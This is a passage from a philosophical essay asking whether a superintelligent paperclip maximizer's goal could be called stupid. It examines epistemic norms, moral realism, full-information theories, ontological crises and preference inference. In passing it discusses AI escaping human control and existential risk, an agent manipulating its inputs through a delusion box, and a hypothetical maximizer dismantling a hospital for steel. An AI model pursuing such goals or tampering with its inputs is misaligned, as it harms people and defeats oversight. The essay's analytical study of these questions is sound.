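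A contrarian expects patterns to break. She gives a sunrise the probability that Laplace's rule gives to a dark day, so her answer is 1/102. An agnostic treats every possible sequence of sunrises and dark days as equally likely, so he learns nothing from the past and his answer is always 1/2.

| Reasoner | Probability of a sunrise on day 1 | After 1 sunrise | After 100 sunrises | Probability given beforehand to 100 sunrises in a row |
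|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of Laplace | 1/2 | 2/3 | 101/102 | 1/101 |
| Agnostic | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | About 8 × 10^(−31) |
| Contrarian | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/102 | About 10^(−160) |

All three are coherent. Their probabilities for each day add up to 1, and no bookmaker could get them to accept a set of bets that would lose them money whatever the sun did. Everyone would still call the contrarian stupid, though she has seen the same sunrises as the others and made no mistake in her arithmetic. Pointing out her bad record won't help, because she thinks a method that has failed 100 times is due for a success.

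When people call someone stupid for believing that the sun won't rise tomorrow, they are criticizing how she reasons from the past to the future, and that criticism is normative. It doesn't depend on her being wrong about the sunrise, because they would call her stupid the evening before and would still do so if a freak disaster then kept the sun from rising.

Researchers face a more ordinary version of the problem whenever data are missing. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, show how little the data can establish without further assumptions. In an invented example, 60% of the people in a survey answer it, and half of those who answer support a new law. Overall support is 30% if none of the other 40% support the law, and 70% if all of them do. Surveying more people won't narrow this range if the same proportion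 don't answer. Researchers often assume that the people who didn't answer resemble those who did, which gives 50%, but the survey answers don't show that this is true.

Election polls in the United States commonly have response rates below 2%, so without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the lowest and highest possible levels of support for a candidate would be more than 98 percentage points apart. Anyone who learns something from such a poll relies on a view about which assumptions are reasonable.

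### The measure's preference for simplicity

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence isn't neutral between the three travellers. It gives each environment a weight that halves with every extra bit in the environment's shortest program. A program that makes the sun rise every day can be very short, while one that stops the sun after exactly 100 days also has to specify the number 100. If that takes seven more bits, the second environment gets 1/128 of the weight of the first. The contrarian's bet on the 101st day succeeds only in the environment with less weight, so it lowers her score.

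This penalty comes from Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter wrote that following it is "generally considered the rational and intelligent thing to do". Most people will agree with them about the sunrises. But including the razor gives their definition a standard for beliefs, and it has none for final goals.

Dominitz and Manski don't accept the standard. They object that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently. They also know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be the real ones, since simple and complex things exist together throughout nature. They accept that simplicity can matter when it means needing less computation. They also cite a recent defence by Tom Sterkenburg, who argues that preferring simplicity is a good means to a learner's ends, even if the truth isn't simple.

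Dominitz and Manski suggest that intelligence is a general ability to specify a realistic set of possibilities. A person can fail at this by being certain of something on weak grounds, or by ignoring credible information. But they admit that this definition only moves the vagueness to the words "realistic" and "credible". Those words are normative too, so they have replaced one epistemic norm with another. Like Legg and Hutter, they don't judge goals. They say that some people may find certain preferences unethical or lacking in common sense, but that decision theory takes preferences as given.

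### Cuneo's argument and Cowie's reply

The philosopher Terence Cuneo uses epistemic norms to defend moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. His opponents include moral error theorists, who hold that moral judgements try to describe moral facts but that no such facts exist. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Normative Web*, a review of his 2007 book of that name, sets out his core argument:

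- If moral facts don't exist, epistemic facts don't exist.
- Epistemic facts exist.
- So moral facts exist.
- If moral facts exist, moral realism is true.
- So moral realism is true.

The irrationality of the contrarian's belief about tomorrow would be an epistemic fact. Sceptics object to moral facts because such facts would bind people regardless of what they want, would be supposed to motivate by their nature, and would be hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world. They also say that moral facts explain little and that disagreement about them never ends. Cuneo replies that epistemic facts share these features. The contrarian ought to expect a sunrise even if she doesn't care about being reasonable, and no scientific instrument can detect that "ought". Anyone who rejects moral facts for these reasons should therefore reject epistemic facts too. But then there would be no reason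 to believe anything, including that there are no epistemic facts.

Philosophers call this a "companions in guilt" argument, because it defends morality by showing that something respectable is open to the same charges. Christopher Cowie's reply, in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015), depends on separating reasons from evidence. Everyone can agree that when a departure board lists a train at 8:25, an 8:25 departure becomes more probable. According to Cowie, Cuneo's argument fails whether or not a reason to believe something is just evidence of this kind. If it is more than that, an error theorist can deny that such reasons exist and still have all the evidence she needs. If it isn't, then a reason for belief is an ordinary fact about probability, which isn't strange in the way that moral facts are supposed to be.

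There is some support for the view that being evidence for a claim is the same as being a reason to believe it. *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, Cowie's survey of the debate, reports Chris Heathwood's point that Moore's question isn't open here. If people know that one claim is evidence for another, it seems pointless to ask whether the first gives them a reason to believe the second.

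The sunrise example shows what is wrong with this reply. Each sunrise raises the probability of the next for the follower of Laplace but lowers it for the contrarian, who would therefore take 100 sunrises as strong evidence that the sun will not rise the next day. What raises a probability depends on the probabilities one starts with. To claim that the sunrises are evidence for another sunrise, Cowie would have to say whose starting probabilities count, and "a reasonable person's" is a normative answer. He acknowledges this difficulty in his survey, along with two related ones: how probable something must be before one may believe it, and which background information counts. The reviewer of Cuneo's book thinks that smoke raises the probability of fire simply because of how the world works. Even if that is true, people have to infer how the world works from what they have seen, and the contrarian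 would infer something else.

Cuneo's argument therefore survives Cowie's dilemma better than Cowie allows, but it is less useful against the paperclip maximizer. The machine can reason well without thinking that anyone ought to reason well, just as a child can speak grammatically without having heard of grammar, so its skill at prediction isn't evidence that it has accepted a normative truth. Even if Cuneo is right that some moral facts exist, we can't infer from that whether the worthlessness of paperclips is one of them.

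### Usefulness as a reason to admit epistemic norms

A defender of the standard definition can offer a different reason for admitting epistemic norms, which is that following them helps an agent achieve almost any goal. A doctor, a thief and a paperclip maximizer all do better if they expect the sun to rise. Hilary Kornblith defends epistemic norms in this way, and the reviewer of Cuneo's book illustrates the idea with an accurate handbook about catching fish. A race of very intelligent cows would admire its accuracy but have little use for it, since they eat grass. Intelligent seals would treat the same facts as advice. People are like the seals when it comes to facts about good reasoning, because they all have an interest in getting things right. The paperclip maximizer would share that interest, but it would have as little use for moral facts as the cows have for facts about fishing.

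Cuneo objects that the defence doesn't work for every agent. People with some bizarre sets of desires would gain nothing from true beliefs, yet epistemic norms seem to apply to them too. A man who aims always to believe the worst of his neighbour may see her rescue children from a fire and be forced to conclude that she is brave. His belief is justified, although it frustrates his aim. In *Morality and Epistemic Judgement*, a review of Cowie's 2020 book, Cuneo and Case add the example of people like the passengers in the film *Wall-E*, whose technology satisfies their desires however badly they think. Cuneo and Case believe these people would still have reason to avoid ignorance and superstition. Cowie holds that the rules of good reasoning are like the rules of a game, and that people should follow them only because it benefits them.

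Those examples matter for the nature of reasons, but a definition of intelligence can have a few exceptions because it only has to measure ability across many goals. Bad reasoning reduces that ability for nearly all of them, while no particular final goal has such a broad effect. Wanting everyone to be happy for its own sake doesn't generally help an agent make paperclips, calculate pi or win at chess, and wanting paperclips doesn't help it make people happy. So usefulness seems to provide the reason that the original argument required.

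Our only grounds for expecting induction to stay useful are inductive. If the travellers are offered an even $10 bet on the next sunrise, the follower of Laplace expects to gain about $9.80 by betting that the sun will rise, and the contrarian expects to gain the same amount by betting that it won't. If each asks which way of reasoning will best serve their goals, each will recommend the one they already use. A paperclip maximizer can't have come to adopt induction by first finding that it leads to more paperclips, since it would have needed induction to find that out.

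Judging agents by their actual results instead of by what anyone expects doesn't remove the preference for simplicity. People who bet on the sun rising have done better so far, but results can be due to luck. That is why Legg and Hutter average over many environments, and their average gives simpler environments more weight.

Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, takes from Roderick Firth the point that people can check whether they have reached the truth only by using the same standards they use to look for it. Even the claim that science predicts better than religious or political authority is a hypothesis that people accept by scientific standards. Putnam accepts this reasoning and says that if it is circular, it is still "justification enough for most of us".

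Shared acceptance of induction is probably enough for a definition of intelligence. Bostrom, the people who call the paperclip maximizer stupid and the machine itself all expect the sun to rise, so a measure that assumes induction doesn't favour any of them. A measure that assumed paperclips were worthless would settle the point they disagree about. This is a good practical reason to leave goals out, but it doesn't prove that norms about belief have firmer foundations than norms about goals. If someone who rejected induction joined the dispute, she could complain that the measure was biased too.

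### Putnam on facts and values

Putnam thinks the contrast between facts and values has been drawn too sharply. Scientists choosing between theories consider how coherent, plausible and simple the theories are, and the physicist Paul Dirac cared about their beauty. These are judgements about what scientists ought to believe, so Putnam counts them as value judgements. From the early 1950s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to replace them with an algorithm for selecting hypotheses, but Putnam thinks he failed. Somebody still has to choose the reference machine for Legg and Hutter's weighting, even though the weighting may look like the rule Carnap wanted.

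Putnam grants that kindness has a different purpose from simplicity and coherence, which help people describe the world correctly. But he rejects the inference that kindness must therefore be a matter of taste. He argues that mathematical statements can be correct or incorrect without describing objects that anyone interacts with. He also complains that people say "that's a value judgement" to stop a discussion that ought to continue. That complaint is a fair reply to someone who dismisses all criticism of the paperclip maximizer's goal as mere preference, though the critic still has to say what is wrong with the goal.

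He also argues that many ordinary words describe and evaluate at once. If a parent hears that her child's teacher is very cruel, she learns something about how he behaves and also hears a criticism of him. Nobody can call him "a very cruel person and a good man" without explaining further. Yet a historian can call a king cruel to explain why his subjects rebelled.

R. M. Hare wanted to split such words into a description and a judgement. "Cruel" might mean "causing deep suffering", with a separate judgement that the action is wrong. Putnam answers that nobody can state the descriptive part without using "cruel" or a synonym. Surgeons caused terrible pain before anaesthetics, but they weren't normally cruel. Somebody who deliberately corrupts a gifted young person to stop her developing her talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Putnam thinks speakers can't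 see why the word fits the second case and not the first unless they can enter into the point of view from which cruelty is bad.

### Whether "intelligent" and "wise" are such words

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* includes "shrewd", "gullible" and "open-minded" among words that combine description and evaluation, so "intelligent" and "wise" are natural candidates. Putnam's example of the teacher suggests a rough test. "He is very intelligent and a terrible man" sounds ordinary, while "he is very wise and a terrible man" needs some explanation. So "wise" seems to include approval of what a person cares about. "Intelligent" usually expresses approval too, but of something narrower, as "good" does in "a good knife", a phrase that can describe a murderer's knife.

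If that is right, the descriptive and evaluative parts of "intelligent" should be fairly easy to separate. Legg and Hutter's formula is one attempt to state the descriptive part. It relies on an epistemic norm but doesn't include approval of the agent's goals. "Wise" is much harder to split. The Berlin definition of wisdom counted the paperclip maximizer as wise because it required only expert knowledge about life. A follower of Putnam would blame this result on removing the evaluation and expecting the rest of the concept to stay the same.

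Even when a word's descriptive and evaluative meanings can't be separated, people can use it correctly without sharing its values. Putnam requires only that a speaker be able to imagine the relevant point of view, and he allows that someone may know an act is cruel, or even evil, and feel no motive to avoid it. So a superintelligence could learn to apply "wise" and "foolish" exactly as people do and still keep making paperclips.

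Philippa Foot thought that a word like "rude" could take people from a description to an evaluation. She argued that an act is rude if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect, and that nobody can consistently accept the description and deny the rudeness. Someone might similarly argue that a mind that would destroy everything for the sake of paperclips has a stupid goal, by the meaning of "stupid". The encyclopedia gives a common reply to Foot. By her reasoning, anyone who admits that a dance is an overt sexual display must admit that it is lewd, and so bad in some way, but plenty of people accept the description and see nothing bad in the dance.

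Foot could answer that a word can apply to something even if somebody refuses to use it, as "prune" applies to a dried plum. But "prune" means only "dried plum". Someone who calls the dance lewd is also saying that there is something wrong with it, which the other person denies.

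## How factual knowledge can change goals

People often change their goals after learning facts. A boy who dreams of being a surgeon may lose interest after watching a few operations, though nobody has proved that he should. The is–ought gap limits what people can deduce from facts, but it doesn't stop facts from affecting what they want. It also allows arguments that combine facts with some other premise. If such effects or arguments worked on every mind, a paperclip maximizer that learned enough would give up its goal, or at least have grounds for doing so.

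### A premise about well-being

The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris argues in his book *The Moral Landscape* (2010) that science can determine human values, a claim he restates in *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape* (2011). He says that values depend on conscious minds because such minds can experience well-being and suffering. Since minds are natural phenomena governed by the laws of nature, he concludes that questions about values must have right and wrong answers that science could in principle discover. On his view, some people and cultures are therefore wrong about what matters.

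Harris needs the premise that well-being matters before he can use facts to condemn the paperclip maximizer's plans. The philosopher Russell Blackford objected in his *Book review* (2010) that this premise "is not an empirical finding". *Science Cannot Determine Human Values* (2016) likewise gives science the subservient role of supplying information that people use in moral reasoning.

Harris admits that he presupposes the value of well-being, but says that every science presupposes some values. Scientists assume that evidence matters, and doctors assume that health does. Nobody calls medicine unscientific because it can't persuade a man who doesn't care about his health. Nor does anyone call it unscientific because "health" is hard to define, though a 30-inch vertical leap is no cause for concern in most people, while a professional basketball player who used to manage 40 inches should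 probably see a doctor. Harris thinks the claim that the worst possible misery for everyone is bad is as basic as the claim that a self-contradictory argument is illogical.

Most people will accept the premise about well-being, and they may be right to. But the comparison with medicine supports Blackford at least as much as Harris. Medical research can show what a drug does to the heart, but a doctor prescribes the drug because her patient wants to live, and a poisoner could use the same research to kill. The comparison with evidence has a different weakness, since a paperclip maximizer can use evidence but has no use for a premise about well-being.

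Part of this dispute is about the word "science". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism*, which methods count as scientific is extremely controversial. If the word covers all careful thought about minds and how they flourish, Harris's premise may count as scientific. But calling it scientific would not give someone who doubted it a reason to accept it.

Harris also argues that people can be wrong to care about something because they don't know what they are missing. He imagines a utopia in which a few people have desires that don't fit it. The dictator Kim Jong Il, for example, finds his cognac less sweet unless millions are starving. Scientists painlessly alter his brain, and he then recognizes that he was wrong to care about that.

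The same procedure could work in reverse. A paperclip maximizer could alter everyone's brain so that they loved paperclips above all else, and they would then agree they had been wrong to care so much about their children. Harris can say that only the first change increases well-being. That is a good reason to prefer it, but it relies on his original premise again. If the maximizer has no experiences, it also isn't missing anything in the way the dictator was.

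Blackford pointed out that a selfish person can always respond to talk of everyone's well-being by asking, "What is that to me?" Harris replies that anyone can ask this about logic or medicine too, and that a moral claim can be true without persuading everybody. He is right about that, but it means the maximizer's plans could be truly terrible even if the machine knew all the science and that knowledge gave it no reason to stop.

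### Discovering what "good" refers to

Other philosophers hope to discover the connection between facts and goodness rather than assume it. Moore's open-question argument doesn't rule this out. As *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* explains, the Cornell realists think a definition of "good" can be true without being true by the meaning of the word, just as "water is H2O" is true but not by the meaning of "water".

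One of them, Boyd (1988), compares goodness to health in *How to Be a Moral Realist*. Health is a cluster of conditions that tend to occur together because each helps sustain the others. It has no short definition, and some cases will always be borderline, but doctors can still make discoveries about it. Boyd thinks goodness is a cluster of things that meet important human needs. These probably include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and physical recreation. In moderation these goods support one another, and Boyd thinks democracy, mutual respect and access to education help hold them together. On his view, an action is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or strengthens whatever holds them together.

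On this view, finding out what belongs in the cluster takes experience. Boyd says people could learn what democracy contributes only after somebody had tried it, and that even the first, limited democracies helped people see how morally peculiar slavery was. People can be badly wrong about goodness and still be talking about it. Before Darwin, nearly all biologists thought God had designed each species, but they still learned a great deal about anatomy. In Boyd's view, "good" refers to the cluster because the cluster has influenced how people use the word, despite their false beliefs.

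If Boyd is right, a superintelligence could discover the nature of goodness better than any human could, and it would see that a universe of paperclips contains none. But this conclusion depends heavily on his theory of how words refer to things. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) reports that philosophers have had difficulty extending this kind of theory to moral words, and that the Cornell realists have struggled to make sense of genuine moral disagreement.

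Imagine a planet of paperclip maximizers that praise one another's plans with the word "good". Paperclip production has always determined how they use the word, so by Boyd's theory it should refer to producing paperclips. They would then be right to say that it would be good to fill the sea with paperclips. A human visitor who says it wouldn't be good would also be right, because her word refers to something else. Yet she and the machines seem to disagree about what to do with the sea. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised this problem with a thought experiment about a planet they called Moral Twin Earth.

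Boyd could accept that the visitor and the machines are talking about different things, since he is explicitly concerned with human goods. But then a maximizer on Earth can agree that its plans aren't good in the human sense and pursue them anyway, as a burglar can agree that his plans are illegal. Boyd himself lists a similar objection, that some "thinking thing" might be entirely rational and find moral judgements irrelevant to its choices.

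### What an agent would want if it knew everything

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, starts with what is good for a particular person. His example is Lonnie, who feels ill on a trip abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no mistakes in working out how to achieve his ends. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

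The question is what Lonnie-Plus would want if he were in Lonnie's place, which can differ from what he wants for himself. He wouldn't want more information for himself, because he already has it all, but he might want Lonnie to look for some. Railton also says that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, and that Lonnie-Plus's opinion reflects those facts rather than making the fluids good for him.

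Loeb (1995) calls such full-information theories "enormously popular". Richard Brandt had proposed one in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), with a test that people could at least begin to carry out. In the test, a person repeatedly thinks about the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, without anyone rewarding, punishing or lecturing her. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy and counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process. For example, a woman who grew up poor might hoard money long after she has plenty. If her desire to hoard faded whenever she thought clearly about how much she had and what she was giving up, it would fail the test.

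Philosophers have raised several objections. David Velleman argued in 1988 that the same fact can be made vivid in different ways. A smoker might read a statistic about lung cancer, study a diagram or watch a film of an operation, and each could affect her desires differently. So there may be no single answer to what she would want if the facts were vivid to her. David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could compare all the lives open to her from the inside. The experience of an Amish woman who knows little of the outside world depends partly on that ignorance, so someone who had already sampled other lives couldn't have it. Connie Rosati asked in 1995 why anyone should defer to her fully informed self, who might have changed so much that her preferences were no more authoritative than a stranger's.

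Railton had noticed part of this problem. He compared it to measuring something with an instrument that disturbs it, and recommended caution about claims that ignore the disturbance.

None of these objections helps people who want to use the test to condemn the paperclip maximizer. Brandt's process works on humans because they learn many of their desires by association, and new associations can weaken old ones. If the machine's makers wrote its utility function as a fixed formula, it could picture grieving families repeatedly and still want paperclips just as much. A machine with the same goal but a more changeable design might lose interest in paperclips, so the result would depend on how the machine worked, not on whether paperclips were worth making. Good desires could also fail the test, since a nurse who kept picturing the worst things she would see at work might stop wanting to be a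 nurse.

The fixed machine also avoids the problems that Velleman, Sobel and Rosati found. It could study every life and every film without changing, and its fully informed self would give a clear answer, which is to make more paperclips.

This wouldn't surprise Railton, who says the value he describes is human value, which exists only because humans do. He allows that even some humans might need rather unappetizing things to flourish, and he would sooner call their desires immoral or philistine than deny that satisfying them could be good for those people.

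### Learning what an end costs

People don't have full information, but their desires can still improve with experience. In Railton's story, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. He sees a sign for 7-Up, buys some because it is familiar, and recovers. After a few more trips he develops a taste for clear drinks when ill, though he may never find out why they help. Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism. It explains how a student who has always meant to be a mathematician might take courses in mathematics and philosophy and find that he prefers philosophy.

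John Dewey claimed more broadly in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that people learn what an end is worth partly by finding out what it takes to achieve it and what else it leads to, rather than choosing ends first and means afterwards. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic story about the origin of roast pork. A house burns down with some pigs inside, and the owners discover that the meat is delicious. Whenever they want roast pork after that, they build a house, put pigs in it and set it on fire. Dewey argued that this is absurd only when people weigh the meal against the house, and that it wouldn't be absurd if an end had its value regardless of the means.

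This is a good description of how people revise their goals. But the people in the story have a reason to weigh the dinner against the house, because they also want somewhere to live. If they cared about nothing but roast pork, burning houses would be a mistake only if some other method produced more of it.

A paperclip maximizer is in that position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dismantling a hospital would provide enough steel for 2 million paperclips, and that angry relatives would then destroy 500,000 of them. The machine counts only paperclips, so it calculates a net gain of 1.5 million and goes ahead. It can learn everything about the patients, including how they will suffer, but this will affect its decision only if it changes one of those numbers.

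Dewey could object that no such agent exists, because real creatures always have many ends, and each end they achieve affects the others. That is plausible for humans, but it is a claim about how minds happen to work, like Heylighen's claim that intelligence needs many values. It doesn't show what would be wrong with an agent that had only one end. Dewey's method would have more effect on a machine with a vague goal. If its makers had told it to make something useful out of the steel, it might learn from experience what counts as useful.

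### When better physics changes the goal

New knowledge can also force an agent to translate its goal into new terms, a difficulty that Taylor raised against Yudkowsky. Peter de Blanc had already tried to solve it in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model of the world may not include atoms, and the agent then can't tell which states of the world it prefers. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean an agent's model of the world.

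He proposes to resolve the crisis by building a map between the models. For each state in the new model, the map gives the probabilities of the old states it might correspond to. The agent can then value the new state by averaging the utilities of those old ones. A program looks for a map that lets each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible, including predictions about what the agent will see.

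De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. In the best map de Blanc's program found in ten runs, each end corresponds to the same end as before, and the center place is about equally likely to correspond to either of the old middle ones. The agent should therefore still go to the right end, as most people would expect.

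The last row of this table applies de Blanc's map to an agent that had a different goal, standing in the third of the four places, and gives a less obvious result.

| Place in the new corridor, from the left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility if the agent wanted the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the agent wanted the third place | 0 | 0 | About 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

One person might say this agent should now go to the fourth place, because that is next to the right end, as the third place used to be. Another might say it should stay in the third. Knowing more about the corridor won't settle which is right. The agent needs a rule for translating its goal, and de Blanc says his own rule is ad hoc and would take too much computing for large models.

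An agent can avoid the crisis if its goals concern only its own inputs, as AIXI's do, because those inputs stay the same when its model of the world changes. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because designers want the agent to affect the world, and an agent that cares only about its inputs may manipulate them, as Ring and Orseau's agent did with the delusion box.

A paperclip maximizer might therefore end up with a new goal just by learning physics. If it decided that only shape mattered, it might make objects too small to hold any paper, whereas a goal of holding paper might require it to make a lot of paper as well. But a sensible translation of the old goal keeps as much of it as possible, so there is no reason to expect the new goal to be better for people. Human goals sometimes do improve when beliefs change. A missionary who stops believing in souls may devote herself to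 relieving poverty instead, but she probably already cared about people.

### Explaining values away

Facts about where a value came from might also undermine it. Richard Joyce imagined a pill that gives people beliefs about Napoleon. Anyone who learned that his belief about Waterloo came from such a pill should stop trusting it until he had checked a history book. In debunking arguments in ethics, evolution plays a role something like the pill's.

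Sharon Street made the best-known argument of this kind in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). People who cared about their children left more descendants than people who didn't, so evolution has had an enormous influence on what people value. Darwin thought that if humans had lived like hive bees, unmarried women would have considered it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Moral realists believe that there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, and Street asked them how evolution's influence is related to those truths. If the two are unrelated, it would be an amazing coincidence for people's values to be correct. Realists could say instead that evolution favoured people who could perceive moral truths. But Street thought it was a better explanation that caring for children leads to more descendants whether or not it is truly good.

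Heylighen's account of how evolution built values into organisms is the same sort of explanation, since it could be correct even if those values were not true.

Boyd draws a more optimistic conclusion from evolution. He thinks it is hardly an accident that people can recognize many of their own and one another's needs. He thinks this makes moral knowledge easier to explain than knowledge of chemistry, because the early chemists who guessed that matter was made of particles were partly lucky. But his argument works only if goodness consists in meeting human needs. Street could ask why anyone should believe that, since evolution has also influenced that judgement.

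Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that evolutionary explanations of morality do not undermine every moral principle. Their exception comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that from the point of view of the universe one individual's good is no more important than another's. Evolution explains why people favour themselves, their families and their allies, but it is hard to see how it could have produced equal concern for strangers. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think people arrived at the principle by reasoning. The ability to reason evolved because it was useful, but it also lets people do advanced mathematics that was no use to their ancestors. On their view, evolution therefore casts doubt on selfishness and favouritism but not on impartial benevolence.

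This is ingenious, but failing to find an evolutionary explanation for a belief isn't much evidence that it is true. Religion might explain the belief instead, or people may have extended their sympathy for relatives to everyone else. Guy Kahane also objected that the principle doesn't specify what is good for anyone. Somebody could follow it perfectly by giving everyone an equal share of paperclips. To rule that out, we have to add that happiness is good and suffering is bad, and evolution can easily explain why people believe this. De Lazari-Radek and Singer have replied that people know pain is bad from experiencing it.

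Debunking arguments don't affect the paperclip maximizer much. They undermine the grounds for a belief, and the machine can want paperclips without believing that paperclips are valuable. People who call its goal stupid do have a belief about value, which evolution helped to shape. So if Street's argument works, it undermines their position more than the machine's, at least if they think the goal is objectively worthless. She wouldn't ask them to stop caring about people, only to stop thinking that the machine has missed a truth that doesn't depend on what anyone values. She also accepts that coherent eccentrics, whose values are strange but consistent, haven't missed such a truth.

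### Working out goals from behaviour

All these arguments depend on the assumption that people know the agent's goal. If they have seen only its behaviour, they have to infer the goal, and more facts about behaviour may not be enough to identify it.

Suppose Ann is playing a game in which pressing the green button wins and pressing the red one loses, and she presses red. She may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose.

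| What Ann wants | How she chooses | Button she presses |
|---|---|---|
| To win | She picks the best button for her goal | Green |
| To win | She picks the worst button for her goal | Red |
| To lose | She picks the best button for her goal | Red |
| To lose | She picks the worst button for her goal | Green |
| Nothing | She always presses red | Red |

Three of the five rows fit what she did. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is completely general. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents her goal, and a "planner", which turns the goal into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer tries to find the correct pair. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, which makes the task easier.

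Even then, any goal fits any behaviour, because we can pair any goal with a planner that ignores goals and does what the person does.

That planner is silly, and researchers usually get rid of silly hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simplicity doesn't help here, because three of the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour are also silly:

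- She has no goal and just behaves as she does.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing, and she succeeds.
- At every moment she wants to do anything except what she is doing, and she fails.

Each explanation is a description of her behaviour plus a short addition. A sensible explanation must also contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than these.

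The sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits the same behavior. If a doctor wants to heal her patients and is fairly good at it, an observer can reverse both her goal and her planner, and say that she wants her patients to stay ill but chooses so badly that she heals them. The two reversals cancel out, so both explanations predict the same behavior in every situation. A programmer could make both reversals by adding little more than two minus signs.

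A small difference in program length can still matter a lot under a weighting like Legg and Hutter's. But either doctor could have the shorter program, depending on the computer language, so simplicity doesn't reliably favour the kind one. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that somebody could design a language in which the right answer was the shortest. They restrict their claims to reasonable languages but, like Leike and Hutter, have no accepted definition of a reasonable language.

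They also conjecture that the sensible explanations are considerably more complicated than the silly ones, and support this with examples of how intricate human biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of somebody's planner would need a figure for every such quirk. It would also depend on who gave it, because people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument.

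Mistakes about goals could be serious. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever an assistant does, it falls short of some possible goal by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. An assistant that can't rule out any goals therefore can't rule out falling short by that much.

They present their result as an instance of Hume's is–ought problem, since it shows that an observer needs "normative assumptions" that don't come from observation. The comparison is a little loose, because Hume was asking what people ought to do, and what a person wants is a descriptive fact about her, even if it is hard to discover. But the missing assumptions are about norms, because they concern what counts as choosing well.

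People make such assumptions all the time, and they usually agree about one another's goals. For example, they might assume that somebody who wants to win will do at least as well as a player who presses buttons at random. Under that assumption, if Ann presses red 100 times in a row, she almost certainly wants to lose or has misunderstood the buttons.

The result also challenges the claim that the paperclip maximizer reasons brilliantly and only its goal is stupid. Judging by behaviour alone, a machine that covers the Earth in paperclips could be a superb planner that wants paperclips, or it could want to make people happy and be so bad at it that it is stupid in the ordinary sense. Telling these apart requires a prior view about what good reasoning looks like. The theorem concerns only behaviour, so engineers could learn more by examining the machine's code. If they found a part that scored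 every plan by the number of paperclips it would produce, they would have strong evidence about the goal, though they would still need a view about which part of a machine counts as its goal.

### What each route needs

Some facts easily support an "ought." In Railton's example, a roof collapsed under snow because its rafters were two inches by six when they ought to have been two by eight. An engineer can restate that "ought" as a fact about what it takes to hold up that much snow, because people who build roofs want them to stay up. Several ways of changing goals also rely on something the agent already wants. Others need a premise about what is good or what it is reasonable to believe.

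| Route | What it needs besides facts about the world | Effect on a fixed paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Harris's argument | The premise that well-being matters | Condemns its plans, but it can reject the premise |
| Boyd's discovery of goodness | The premise that human goods are what goodness is for any agent | Condemns its plans, but it can say that it doesn't want human goods |
| Full information as a test of what is good | The premise that what an informed agent would want is good for it | Its goal passes |
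| Debunking | A norm about when to trust a belief | None, if it has no belief that paperclips are valuable |
| Inferring a goal from behaviour | A view about what counts as choosing well | Without one, its goal is unknown |
| Vivid exposure as a cause of change | Desires that respond to it | None |
| Learning costs and consequences | At least one other goal, or a vague one | Better methods, but the same goal |
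| Translating a goal into a new model | An existing goal and a rule for translating it | Possibly a new goal, but not a kinder one |

The rule for translating a goal is the hardest item to classify. A machine's makers could build the rule in, and it would then work without the machine accepting any premise. But to get the correct translation, they would have to decide what had mattered about the old goal. They might not care if the goal were to make paperclips. For a machine meant to look after people, they would need to know which features of a person it should still care about when its understanding of people changed, and they couldn't learn that from physics alone.

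## Would an agent that understood morality give up a bad goal?

People sometimes question whether a goal is worthwhile, decide that it isn't, and give it up. A superintelligence should be better at this, since it is better at thinking in general. So one might expect a paperclip maximizer to ask whether paperclips are worth making, see that they aren't, and stop.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this idea against the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. They set the argument out as two premises and a conclusion:

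- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which is the whole range of human abilities at a higher level. The claim that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence is true only of instrumental intelligence, because a machine with general intelligence could also reflect on its goal. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow.

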